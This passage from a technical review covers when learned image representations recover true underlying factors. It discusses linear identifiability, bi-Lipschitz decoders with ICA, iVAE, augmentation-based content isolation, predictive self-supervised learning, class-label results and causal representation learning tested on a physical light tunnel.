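The rival codes could also prevent statistical identifiability, meaning agreement between training runs, since one run could learn a and b and the next a′ and b′. But assumptions about the network and its training can be enough to secure this agreement. Structural identifiability, meaning a match with the true factors, also requires assumptions about the world. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. With enough data, every fit produces the same line, even though the true relationship is curved.

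Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that runs agree up to a linear map for a large family of networks, including ordinary image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. In these networks an encoder turns the input x into codes f(x), each possible answer y has its own list of weights g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Suppose two trained networks assign the same probabilities to every answer for every input. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, y and y₀, gives

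f₁(x) · [g₁(y) − g₁(y₀)] = f₂(x) · [g₂(y) − g₂(y₀)].

Each further answer y gives another linear equation of this kind. If there are M codes, and M of these equations have linearly independent weight differences in both networks, solving them gives f₁(x) = A f₂(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input. A classifier therefore needs at least M + 1 classes. One with 64 codes and ten classes does not meet this condition, so some directions among its codes have no effect on the relative probabilities of the answers and can differ freely from run to run.

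Roeder and colleagues compared real networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of codes as correlated as possible. They trained pairs of networks to match the top half of a small photograph to its bottom half. The networks' codes became more linearly similar with more training, more data and larger networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layer was more similar between models than three earlier layers were. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the last layer.

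The proof requires exactly equal predictions, which real training runs never produce. Nelson and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Nielsen and others found that two models can make close predictions, by the standard measure of difference, and still have quite different codes.

### Limiting how much the decoder can stretch

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers and to autoencoders, which rebuild their input, and they allow the runs to differ slightly. Let f₁ and f₂ be the encoders from any two runs that reach the lowest possible expected loss. The representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to a class H if some transformation h in H gives

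‖f₁(x) − h(f₂(x))‖ ≤ ε

for essentially every image x. The structural version replaces one of the encoders with the true factors u(x) and requires ‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε. With ε = 0, both become exact.

The size of ε depends on the decoder g, the part of the network that turns the codes into its output. The decoder is bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if, for nearby codes z and z′,

‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z − z′‖.

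In other words, it can stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Suppose two runs give the same outputs. Going from the first run's codes to the shared output, and from there back to the second run's codes, changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves every distance must be close to a rigid motion, which consists of rotations, reflections and shifts. The codes of the two runs therefore match up to a rigid motion, with a tolerance of

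ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the space of codes and c depends only on the number of codes. The proof also assumes a smooth, invertible decoder and codes that fill a region without holes or dents.

The formula gives the right direction, but its numerical guarantee is very weak. For three codes, c is about 18.8, so a decoder that changes distances by at most 1 percent has a tolerance of 2.7 times the diameter of the whole space, which guarantees nothing. The experiments have to show whether real networks do better.

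Linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation. If it converges well, only the order and signs of the codes remain ambiguous, up to a new tolerance of Kε + K′ε², where the constants K and K′ do not depend on ε.

Nelson and colleagues move from agreement between runs to recovery of the true factors by placing the same limit on the process that generates the images. They assume that this process, the true mixing function, is smooth, invertible and bi-Lipschitz, that the factors are independent and non-normal, and that the autoencoder reconstructs every image perfectly. Under these conditions, an autoencoder followed by ICA recovers the factors up to order and sign, within a tolerance.

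The impossibility theorem does not apply to this result because the theorem allows any mixing function, while this result limits stretching. For example, if one scene has reflectance and light both at their 90th percentiles and another has both at their 99th, the scenes are 12.7 percentile points apart. The rival codes place them only 3.5 points apart, so a decoder using those codes would have to magnify the gap by a factor of about 3.7. Near the middle of the range, it would not have to magnify distances at all. If the true mixing function preserves distances, a tight limit on the decoder rules these rivals out. It does not rule out a′ and b′ in the original normal example, because a plain rotation preserves every distance. The result therefore also needs non-normal factors, which allow ICA to find the right rotation.

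### From handwritten digits to cell images

Nelson and colleagues first trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits, with a design that let them control how much the decoder could stretch. As the estimated stretching fell, so did the mismatch between the two runs, roughly along the predicted curve. The autoencoders did not rebuild the digits perfectly, but agreement between runs does not require that.

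In larger pretrained networks, ICA removed only part of the mismatch that a rigid motion could remove. For the two copies of ResNet-18 described earlier, one-to-one matching left a mismatch of 0.382. Nelson and colleagues used both networks' codes for the same images to fit the best rigid motion, which lowered the mismatch to 0.206. ICA, which worked on each network separately, lowered it to 0.312, a reduction 40 percent as large. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, ICA achieved 59 percent of the rigid motion's reduction.

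The disentanglement tests used ordinary autoencoders on four image collections with known factors. The table gives modularity, which measures how far each code depends on only one factor (1 is best).

| Images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, simple rendered shapes | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D, rendered living room | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
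| Isaac3D, rendered kitchen | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D, photographs of a robot set-up | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

β-VAE is one of the six methods in Locatello and colleagues' study, and QLAE is an autoencoder whose codes can take only discrete values. ICA made a large difference on the rendered images, which is impressive for such a simple addition. On the photographs, the gain of 0.02 was well within the variation between runs. Nelson and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but their main comparison leaves out models with discrete codes, and QLAE has the higher score on all four collections. They also used labels to select the best settings, following the protocol of an earlier study. The scores therefore show what the method can reach, but not that someone without labels would find those settings.

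The last test used microscope images of cells and OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder. Biologists treated some of the cells by altering a gene, and a classifier had to distinguish these from untreated cells. The nuisance factors were batch effects, differences between experiments such as a change of microscope. The classifier was trained on some plates of cells and tested on others. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random treated image above a random untreated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

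Averaged over the six genes, the AUROC was 0.690 with the original codes, 0.717 after whitening, 0.703 after whitening and a random rotation, and 0.733 after whitening and ICA. ICA had the highest score for every gene, so its choice of axes helped, although whitening alone accounted for more than half of the improvement. The classifier was a set of decision trees, which split on one code at a time and so benefit when useful information is concentrated in a few codes. ICA concentrated it, widening the advantage of the top quarter of the codes over the rest in predicting the treatment. These results are good evidence that ICA made the codes more useful on new plates, but weaker evidence that the codes match true biological factors, because nobody knows what those factors are.

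### Whether real images meet the assumption

The limit on stretching holds exactly for a white square of fixed size that slides across a black background. Each small step turns the same number of pixels white on one side and black on the other, wherever the square starts. If the square's size also varies, the same step changes more pixels when the square is larger, so the limit holds only with a looser constant.

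Lighting raises a similar problem. One more unit of illumination adds 0.8 to a pixel on a pale patch and 0.4 to one on a dark patch, so the same change of light alters an image of pale surfaces twice as much as an image of dark ones. Taking the logarithm of each pixel and of the illumination removes this difference, so the assumption can hold in one set of units and fail in another. No choice of units solves the problem of occlusion. When a ball rolls behind a wall, its position changes but the image may not, and the mixing function is then not invertible.

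In rendered scenes, a researcher can check the limit on the mixing function directly by comparing distances between the renderer's settings, which are the true factors, with distances between images. For ordinary photographs the true factors are usually unknown, so this check isn't possible. Nelson and colleagues call the difficulty of testing their bi-Lipschitz assumptions the main limitation of their work. They point out that common training techniques, such as penalising large weights, tend to keep a network from stretching distances too much. That supports the assumption about the decoder, whose stretching a researcher can estimate by making small changes to the codes, but it isn't evidence about how light, surfaces and cameras produce an image.

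The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful for many image collections. Boats usually appear with water, and headlights are usually on when the sky is dark. ICA still returns codes for such images, but the theorem does not guarantee that these codes are the factors. Other methods therefore add information that single images lack, such as a second view of the same scene or a label.

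## Do paired views, prediction or labels make the factors recoverable?

Knowing when each photograph was taken can be enough to rule out rival codes. Consider again a, the logarithm of reflectance, and b, the logarithm of illumination, and the rotated rivals a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2. The covariance of a′ and b′ is (Var(a) − Var(b))/2. Suppose a and b are independent all day and both have variance 1 in the morning, but passing clouds raise the variance of b to 4 in the afternoon. The covariance of the rivals is then 0 in the morning and −1.5 in the afternoon, so a method that requires independent codes within each half of the day will reject them.

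### An observed variable that shifts the factors

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built a general guarantee on this idea. They assume that each image comes with an observed variable u, such as a time, a class label or an earlier frame, and that the factors v₁, …, vₖ are independent given u:

p(v₁, …, vₖ | u) = p(v₁ | u) × … × p(vₖ | u).

The mixing function can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that different factor values never produce the same image. Each factor's distribution must belong to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution, and u must vary enough to shift the distributions of all the factors.

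How much the method recovers depends on how the distributions shift. If the afternoon were brighter on average but no more variable, a′ and b′ would be independent all day, and the method could not rule them out. Some linear mixing remains when u changes only the averages, but when u also changes the spread, usually only a reordering remains, so each code is a function of one factor.

The method, iVAE, is a variational autoencoder in which the prior distribution of the codes depends on u. On synthetic data with known factors, it closely approximated the true joint distribution of factors and data, while a version without u did not. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists four conditions that training must meet for the guarantee to hold, and no real training run meets them all: an infinitely flexible model, a fitted family that contains the true distribution of the factors given the data, infinite data,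 and the best possible solution.

iVAE also has to generate the whole image. Apart from simple additive noise, everything that changes the picture needs a code, including lamps and backgrounds that the task will never use. All of these factors must also be independent given u. If u is the time of day, boats and water violate this assumption because they tend to appear together at any hour.

### Two views with the same content

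Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled images, often by comparing two altered copies of the same image. The alterations, such as crops and colour changes, are supposed to leave the important properties alone. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what an encoder learns from such pairs. They call the factors that stay fixed content, s, and those that may change style, n. The two views are then

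x = g(s, n) and x′ = g(s, n′).

The theorem allows content and style to depend on each other, and allows the factors within each group to do the same. This is a major advance on methods that need independent factors. The tradeoff is that the theorem covers only the separation of content from style, not the separation of individual content factors.

The version closest to common practice trains an encoder f, with as many codes as there are content factors and every code between 0 and 1, to minimise

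average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² − H(f(x)).

The first term is the mismatch between the views. H is entropy, which reaches its maximum of 0 when the codes fill their range evenly. Suppose reflectance is the content and light is the style, both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second view gets a new, independent light value. An encoder that returns the light has an entropy of 0 but an average mismatch of 1/6, so its loss is 1/6. One that always returns the same number has no mismatch, but its entropy is minus infinity, so its loss is infinite. One that returns the reflectance has a loss of 0, the lowest possible.

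The proof generalises this example in three steps:

1. Some function spreads the content evenly over the range of the codes. An encoder that extracts the content and applies this function has zero mismatch and maximum entropy. Every other encoder with the lowest loss must therefore have both properties too.
2. Suppose the codes of such an encoder still depended on a style factor. Then, in some region, a small change in that factor would change the codes. Every style factor has some chance of changing between views, and of moving to any value near its old one. Some pairs would therefore have different codes, and the mismatch could not be zero.
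3. The codes therefore depend on content alone. They also fill their range evenly, and a smooth function of the content can do this only if it is invertible. No content has been lost.

The codes equal h(s) for some invertible function h. But h can combine the content factors in any invertible way, so the rivals from the impossibility theorem remain possible within the content block. The proof also requires the mixing function to be smooth and invertible, and the content to be exactly equal in the two views.

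In a numerical test with five content and five style factors, a non-linear probe predicted content from the codes with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. The R² for style was 0.07 when all factors were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. The higher figure is consistent with the theorem, because content partly predicts style when the two are dependent.

### What crops and colour changes remove

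To test the theorem on images, von Kügelgen and colleagues made Causal3DIdent, a collection of rendered scenes that each show one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. Some of the factors depend on each other. For instance, hares tend to take on the colours of their surroundings. The researchers made pairs either by altering the finished image or by changing the factors and using the matching render. They then trained an encoder with eight codes and probed it. The score for the object's class is the probe's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.14. The other scores are R².

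| Difference between the two views | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| new hues in the scene | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| new positions and hues in the scene | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

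When cropping was the only augmentation, the encoder's codes were useless for identifying objects. They recorded the background colour and almost nothing else, although by the theorem they should have kept the object's class, which never changes between crops of the same picture. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the encoder found a shortcut. Editing a finished picture can also introduce variation that no setting of the renderer produces. For example, distortion changes colour in about three independent ways, while each hue in the dataset varies in only one.

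Combining crops with colour distortion, as is standard, gave perfect recognition. The paper concludes that this combination isolates class as the only content, but its scores don't fully support this, because a probe could still recover the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93. Recolouring and cropping a photograph do not move the spotlight, so its position counts as content in training. Among the kinds of pair that gave perfect recognition, only those made by moving the spotlight in the scene removed nearly all the information about its position.

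The number of codes also affected what the encoder learned in the numerical tests. With fewer codes than content factors, it learned a mixture of the content. When there were more, it used the extra codes for style, which raises the entropy. The paper advises particular caution in fields such as medical imaging, because the choice of alterations determines what counts as content.

### Clean content can leave the light mixed

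Pairs of images that share a surface can isolate its reflectance but still leave the learned code for the light dependent on it. Suppose a surface has reflectance r, and the direction of the light, ℓ, is measured as a fraction of a full turn, evenly spread and independent of r. A model could instead encode the light as m = ℓ − r, adding 1 if the result is negative. When ℓ is 0.5, m is 0.7 for a surface of reflectance 0.8 and 0.1 for one of reflectance 0.4. Since m is also evenly spread and independent of r, a model that uses r and m can produce exactly the same pairs as one that uses r and ℓ. But changing r in that model while holding m fixed also changes the direction of the light.

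*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines terms that describe this case. A code is consistent with a factor if fixing the code fixes the factor, whatever the other codes do. It is restricted to a factor if changing the code changes no other factor. A code disentangles a factor if it is both consistent with it and restricted to it. Here the code r is consistent with reflectance but not restricted to it, so it does not disentangle reflectance.

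One of their rules for combining sources of information is that a group of codes is consistent exactly when the remaining codes are restricted. Adding pairs that share the light but show different surfaces would make the light code consistent, which would restrict the reflectance code and disentangle both factors. This requires knowing which factor each pair shares, but not measuring the light or the reflectance. Shu and colleagues also analyse labels for some of the factors, and comparisons such as which of two objects is larger. They find that labels for style alone do not guarantee that a model separates style from content.

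All this assumes that the image determines every factor exactly and that the model matches the distribution of pairs exactly. A nuisance factor can therefore go unmeasured, as long as the image fully determines it.

### Photographs of one room under two lights

*Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) applies paired views to real photographs. It uses 1,015 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings, and trains on 985 of them. The encoder produces a set of scene codes and a lighting code for each photograph. The decoder takes the scene codes from one photograph and the lighting code from another of the same room, and is trained to reproduce the second photograph. One penalty makes the scene codes of the two photographs similar, and another keeps the codes spread out so that they cannot all collapse to one value.

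In this training, the lighting code comes from the same photograph that the decoder has to reproduce, so training could succeed even if the code carried the whole picture instead of just the lighting. To prevent this, the network multiplies each feature by 1 + α tanh(·), where the lighting code determines the term in brackets and α is 0.005. The lighting code can therefore change any single feature by at most half a percent. It has to act on many features at once to have a visible effect, which suits lighting because light usually varies smoothly across a room.

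In the test, the lighting code came from a photograph of a different room. The table gives the root-mean-square pixel error before and after correcting for overall colour. SA-AE is an earlier relighting network.

| Method | Lighting labels | Error | Error after colour correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| photograph left unchanged | no | 0.384 | 0.312 |
| SA-AE | yes | 0.288 | 0.232 |
| SA-AE | no | 0.443 | 0.317 |
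| *Latent Intrinsics* | no | 0.297 | 0.222 |
| *Latent Intrinsics* without the limit on the lighting code | no | 0.471 | 0.352 |

Paired photographs were not enough by themselves, because relighting without the limit gave worse results than leaving the image unchanged. With the limit, the method nearly matched a network that had lighting labels, and beat it after colour correction. These results from real rooms are encouraging, but a low pixel error does not show that the lighting code is free of information about surfaces, and the paper does not prove this either.

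### When the signal itself is unpredictable

The content theorem requires the signal to be identical in both views, which is rarely true of video. If a ball rolls across a bumpy table, the bumps make its next position partly unpredictable, and camera noise does the same to the next frame. An encoder that keeps only what it can predict exactly would discard the ball's position along with the noise. But a bump affects every later frame, while the noise in one frame doesn't affect the next.

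*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) proves that predictive learning can identify a signal that depends on context, even when each image also contains nuisance variation specific to that image. Let c be the context, such as earlier frames and actions. The image is x = g(s, n), where the signal s varies randomly around a value that depends on c, and the nuisance n is independent of c given s.

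A second encoder turns the observed context into codes z_c, and a predictor μ uses them to predict z, the codes of the current image. In the common Gaussian case, training maximises

H(z) − average of ‖z − μ(z_c)‖² / (2σ²).

This objective closely resembles the one for paired views, except that the codes have to match a prediction instead of the codes of another view. Maximising it makes the codes keep all the information that the context and the signal share, and makes their scatter around the prediction normally distributed.

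The theorem assumes that the true signal also scatters normally around its predicted value, with the same covariance in every context. The contexts must be varied enough to move the prediction in every direction of the signal space, and the signal must truly vary in all those directions. The strongest assumption is that training reaches the ideal optimum, where the codes match the model exactly and lose no predictable information. This also requires the images themselves to preserve that information. Then

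s = Az + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. There must be at least as many codes as signal factors, and if the numbers are equal, A is invertible.

The proof compares two contexts, c₀ and c₁. At the optimum, s and z hold the same information about the context, so they must favour c₁ over c₀ equally strongly:

p(s | c₁) / p(s | c₀) = p(z | c₁) / p(z | c₀).

The logarithm of such a ratio is linear when both distributions are normal with the same variance. Suppose s has variance 1 and predicted values of 0 and 1 in two contexts. Its log ratio is s − 0.5. If z has variance 4 and predicted values of 3 and 5 in the same contexts, its log ratio is z/2 − 2. Setting the two log ratios equal gives s = z/2 − 1.5. With several signal factors, each further context adds a linear equation, and enough of these equations determine A and b. Mikulasch and Zenke verified the later steps of the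 general proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematics, but not the opening argument about information.

They also bound the recovery error when training falls short of the optimum by Δ nats. The bound assumes that there are as many codes as signal factors, and that each factor has a variance of 1, of which the context predicts a share ρ². The squared error of the best affine readout, summed over the factors, is then at most (e^(2Δ) − 1)/ρ². For Δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.13 when the context predicts 81 percent of the variance and 2.6 when it predicts 4 percent. Recovery can therefore be poor for factors that the context hardly predicts.

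### The nuisance may stay

Nothing in s = Az + b forces the nuisance out of the codes. Suppose the signal is one number, the nuisance is another with the same random spread, and the encoder returns

z₁ = (s + n)/√2 and z₂ = (s − n)/√2.

Then s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, as the theorem guarantees, and a linear probe scores an R² of 1. But both codes change whenever the nuisance does. The theorem rules this out only when there are no more codes than signal factors, and in practice nobody knows how many signal factors there are. Mikulasch and Zenke point out that maximising entropy should even make the encoder more likely to fill spare codes with nuisance. In the Gaussian case, they prove that a linear map can separate the codes into the signal and a remainder independent of it, but finding that map requires known values of the signal.

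The test of the theory used pairs of Causal3DIdent images. In one version, the object's position, rotation and hue carried over from the first image to the second with a correlation of about 0.9, while the lighting and background were resampled. In the other, the lighting and background carried over and the object's properties were resampled. The encoder had ten codes. "Stein" and "logdet" are two ways of estimating the entropy during training. The scores are R² for a linear probe, averaged over five runs.

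| Factor | Object is signal, Stein | Object is signal, logdet | Environment is signal, Stein | Environment is signal, logdet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object position (three axes) | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.04, 0.64, 0.38 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.00 |
| object rotation (three angles) | 0.95, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.94, 0.91 | 0.07, 0.03, 0.05 | −0.01, 0.00, −0.01 |
| object hue | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
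| spotlight position | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| spotlight hue | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| background hue | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The encoder learned whichever factors carried over, even though the images came from the same collection. The Stein version recovered every signal factor but also kept some information about nuisance factors. A non-linear probe found more of this information, raising the R² for background hue from 0.37 to 0.55. The logdet version kept less of it but partly lost the spotlight's hue when that was a signal factor, probably because some of the five runs failed. Two other estimators did worse on some factors, and one of them recovered an angle of the object's rotation with an R² of only 0.24.

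In numerical tests, Mikulasch and Zenke also let two of the five nuisance factors persist from step to step. The encoder had only five codes, enough for the five signal factors but not for the persistent nuisance factors as well. When the persistent nuisance had a correlation of 0.5 between steps, it stayed out of the codes for all but one of the estimators. At 0.8, close to the signal's 0.9, the Stein version's R² was 0.84 for the signal and 0.39 for the persistent nuisance.

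### A hopping robot and an image decoder

The most demanding test used a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper. Mikulasch and Zenke trained on 100,000 eight-frame clips and resampled the robot's colours, the camera position, the lighting and a patterned background in every frame. The encoder had 16 codes, and the predictor also received the commands sent to the robot.

A linear probe recovered the hopper's seven position variables with an average R² of 0.85 for the Stein version and 0.87 for logdet. With 128 codes, Stein reached 0.94. The hopper does not follow the Gaussian assumptions exactly, and the codes did not confine the position information to a separate subspace. After the researchers removed the directions that the best linear probe used, they could still predict the positions from the rest of the 16 codes with an R² of 0.74 for Stein. The model could still simulate the robot's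 motion for more frames than any training clip contained.

Mikulasch and Zenke then added a decoder that had to rebuild each image, and let its errors train the encoder too. The probe could no longer recover the robot's state, but the codes consistently held parts of the nuisance. Training a network to predict the next image, without predicting codes, worked no better. They argue that a decoder has to model everything in the picture, and that theirs was too simple for such complicated nuisances. A more flexible decoder might do better, so rebuilding images may not always harm recovery, but the experiment shows a practical drawback of methods that must generate the whole image, such as iVAE.

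### What class labels determine

Roeder and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, shows that two classifiers with identical predictions have codes that match up to a linear map. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, go further and compare a classifier's codes with the true factors. They treat the factors of each image as a point z* on a sphere. Every class y has a centre v_y on the sphere, and its images scatter around the centre in all directions alike, with the same concentration κ for every class:

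p(z* | y) ∝ exp(κ v_y · z*).

If the classes are equally common, the log ratio between the true probabilities of classes y and y₀ is κ(v_y − v_y₀) · z*. A standard classifier with codes f(x), class weights w_y and scale β computes the same ratio as β(w_y − w_y₀) · f(x). Perfect training makes the two expressions equal, and with enough well-spread classes, these equations give the true factors as a linear function of the codes. In effect, the true process replaces the second network in Roeder and colleagues' argument.

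The formula also shows that labels do not reveal the lighting if its average is the same in every class. The class centres then do not differ in the lighting direction, so lighting drops out of every equation. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the centres to be spread out. Class labels may therefore help to recover lighting when it is correlated with the class, which is also when a classifier is most likely to misuse it.

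Reizinger and colleagues report linear recovery on simulated data that fit their assumptions and on a standard set of disentanglement benchmarks. They also find that a linear probe can predict stand-ins for factors of variation in real photographs from the codes of networks trained on ImageNet. This result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since a linear probe can succeed on some properties even if the codes don't match the factors as a whole.

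Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows what predictions alone cannot settle. Split a classifier into an encoder h and a final part c that turns codes into an answer. Now append another code q(x), such as the direction of the light, and let the final part ignore it:

new codes = (h(x), q(x)), new answer = c(h(x)).

The predictions and the loss stay the same, but a representation that was invariant to lighting no longer is. So predictions determine a property of the representation only if every allowed pair of encoder and final part that makes those predictions has that property. Invariance to lighting fails this test unless the network's design or training rules out the extra code.

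The two results are compatible. Reizinger and colleagues assume that the number of codes equals the number of dimensions in the factor space, so every code is needed to represent the factors. With more codes, the factors can remain linearly recoverable while the representation also contains arbitrary other information. Sevetlidis also compared networks trained on Waterbirds, the bird images with land or water backgrounds. Different training constraints produced different representations with similar accuracy, so the ambiguity also occurs outside artificial constructions.

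### Which assumptions hold for ordinary photographs

Digitally edited copies of a photograph meet the requirement of shared content almost by definition. However, software that can recolour a picture cannot show how the scene would look with the lamp on the other side unless it already has a good model of surfaces and light. Photographs of a still room under different lamps do show this, and the camera can be fixed so that little else changes. Outdoors, two photographs taken an hour apart differ in people, cars and leaves as well as sunlight. Their content is then only approximately the same, which the content theorem does not cover.

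iVAE's assumption looks harder to satisfy. A timestamp or location is easy to record and certainly shifts the distribution of light. It is much less plausible that everything in a street becomes independent once the time and place are given. Nor do ordinary classes look like equally round clusters: photographs of boats probably vary far more than photographs of tennis balls. Occlusion is a problem for all these theorems in some form. The predictive theorem does not require an invertible mixing function, but it does require the image to preserve everything about the signal that the context could predict.

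Private nuisance describes sensor noise well, and perhaps flicker, but not sunlight. The hopper's illumination was new in every frame, whereas the light on a real road barely changes between frames, so training an encoder to predict the next frame encourages it to retain information about the light. Training on frames several hours apart would make the light less predictable, but most of the traffic would also have changed by then.

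## Do interventions recover the factors, and does this work with a real camera?

An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor in a scene. For example, an engineer can sometimes change the lighting instead of waiting hours for it to change on its own. Causal representation learning compares images taken with and without interventions and uses the differences to recover the factors behind the images.

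Unlike linear ICA and iVAE, it allows factors to cause one another. Each factor has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes, and the joint distribution is the product of all the mechanisms:

p(v₁, …, vₖ) = p(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × p(vₖ | causes of vₖ).

An intervention replaces the mechanism of its target variable and leaves the others unchanged. A soft intervention changes how the target depends on its causes, while a hard intervention removes that dependence. The images collected under one set of mechanisms form an environment. These methods compare whole distributions of images, so, unlike paired views, images from different environments don't have to show the same scene.

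### How a difference between environments points to a factor

Suppose a lamp brightens when a dark surface is in front of the camera, so reflectance now affects illumination. As before, let a be the logarithm of reflectance and b the logarithm of illumination. Here a is a standard normal variable, and b is −a plus normal noise with variance 1.

The score function of a distribution is the gradient of its log density. It has one entry per factor, which gives the rate at which the log density rises as that factor increases. (It has nothing to do with the scores that grade an encoder.) Apart from a constant, the log density here is −a²/2 − (a + b)²/2, so the score function is

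(−2a − b, −a − b).

Now someone brings in paler surfaces, which raises the mean of a from 0 to 1. The score function becomes (1 − 2a − b, −a − b), and subtracting the old one leaves (1, 0), where only the reflectance entry is non-zero. The average illumination also changes, because the lamp dims for pale surfaces, but the lamp still responds to surfaces in the same way, so the term for its mechanism cancels in the subtraction.

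An intervention on an effect is harder to locate. If someone disconnects the automatic control and sets b randomly with mean 0 and variance 1, the difference from the original score function is (a + b, a). Both entries are non-zero because the lamp's old mechanism depended on the surface. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) gives the general rule that, under a mild condition, a factor's entry changes exactly when the intervention targets that factor or one of its direct effects.

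A second environment with the control disconnected solves the problem. If the lamp now varies around 1 instead of 0, the difference between the two disconnected environments is (0, 1), which is nonzero only in the lamp's entry. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes how to turn this property into a training objective by searching for an encoder whose codes change in only one entry between the environments in each such pair.

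This objective rules out the rotated codes a′ and b′, which are the scaled sum and difference of a and b. In those codes, the difference (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) becomes (0.71, −0.71), so each intervention seems to change two factors. Suitable interventions on every factor determine the codes up to their order and an invertible function applied to each one.

### What the guarantees assume

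Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, set out the assumptions behind existing guarantees for general non-linear mixing:

- **One target at a time.** Each environment changes the mechanism of the surface or of the lamp, but never both.
- **Hard interventions.** The lamp stops responding to the surface.
- **Pairs.** Every factor has two environments in which it is the target.
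- **Distinct pairs.** The log densities of the target in the two environments have different slopes at almost every value.
- **Independent samples.** The images are not successive frames of a video.
- **A known number of factors.** The encoder has exactly as many codes as there are factors.

The mixing function must also be smooth and noise-free, so that the same factors always produce exactly the same image, and different factors must always produce different images.

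Some methods replace one of these assumptions with another. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) allows an intervention to change several unknown factors at once, but requires the factors to combine linearly. There is also little theory about how many images a method needs or what happens when an assumption is slightly wrong, and *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models* lists both as underexplored.

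### A light tunnel with five known inputs

Every real camera violates the assumption of noise-free mixing. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a physical device built to find out how much this matters.

The device is a long chamber with a light source, two polarizers in rotating frames, a camera and several light sensors. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarizers. These inputs are the true factors, so the researchers know their values for every image.

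Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights until the image is overexposed. The polarizers, set at angles θ₁ and θ₂, multiply the light's intensity by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so setting them 60 degrees apart cuts it to a quarter. They also distort the colour when they are nearly at right angles. Since the formula depends only on the difference between the angles, an encoder needs subtler cues to recover each angle separately.

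Those cues are in the images. Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with known inputs, and it predicted the inputs for 500 other images with an R² of 0.976. On a separate collection for one of the methods, the R² was 0.914.

They also built a simulator that uses a simple neural network to turn the five inputs into a noise-free image. Running each method on both real and simulated images helps show whether a failure comes from the real camera. Because the researchers chose the inputs, including how one influences another, the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function, not about causal relations in nature.

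### What the three methods recovered

The contrastive method, which Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023, learns by distinguishing ordinary images from images taken under an intervention. It assumes linear causal relations with normal noise, and Gamella and colleagues sampled the inputs to match these assumptions. They took 10,000 images without an intervention and 10,000 under each of five interventions, each of which shifted the mean of one input.

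CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues, 2022) learns from a sequence of images and assigns a group of codes to each factor. As *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) explains, it must be given the target of the intervention at every step. Gamella and colleagues recorded a separate sequence of 100,000 images for CITRIS. At each step, they reset one of the inputs to a random value with a probability of 70 percent.

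The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Measure | Ideal value | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² of each group for its own factor | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² of a group for a different factor | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones. MCC has weaknesses as a measure, but they are unlikely to explain such a large drop. The five runs on real images also produced very different causal graphs.

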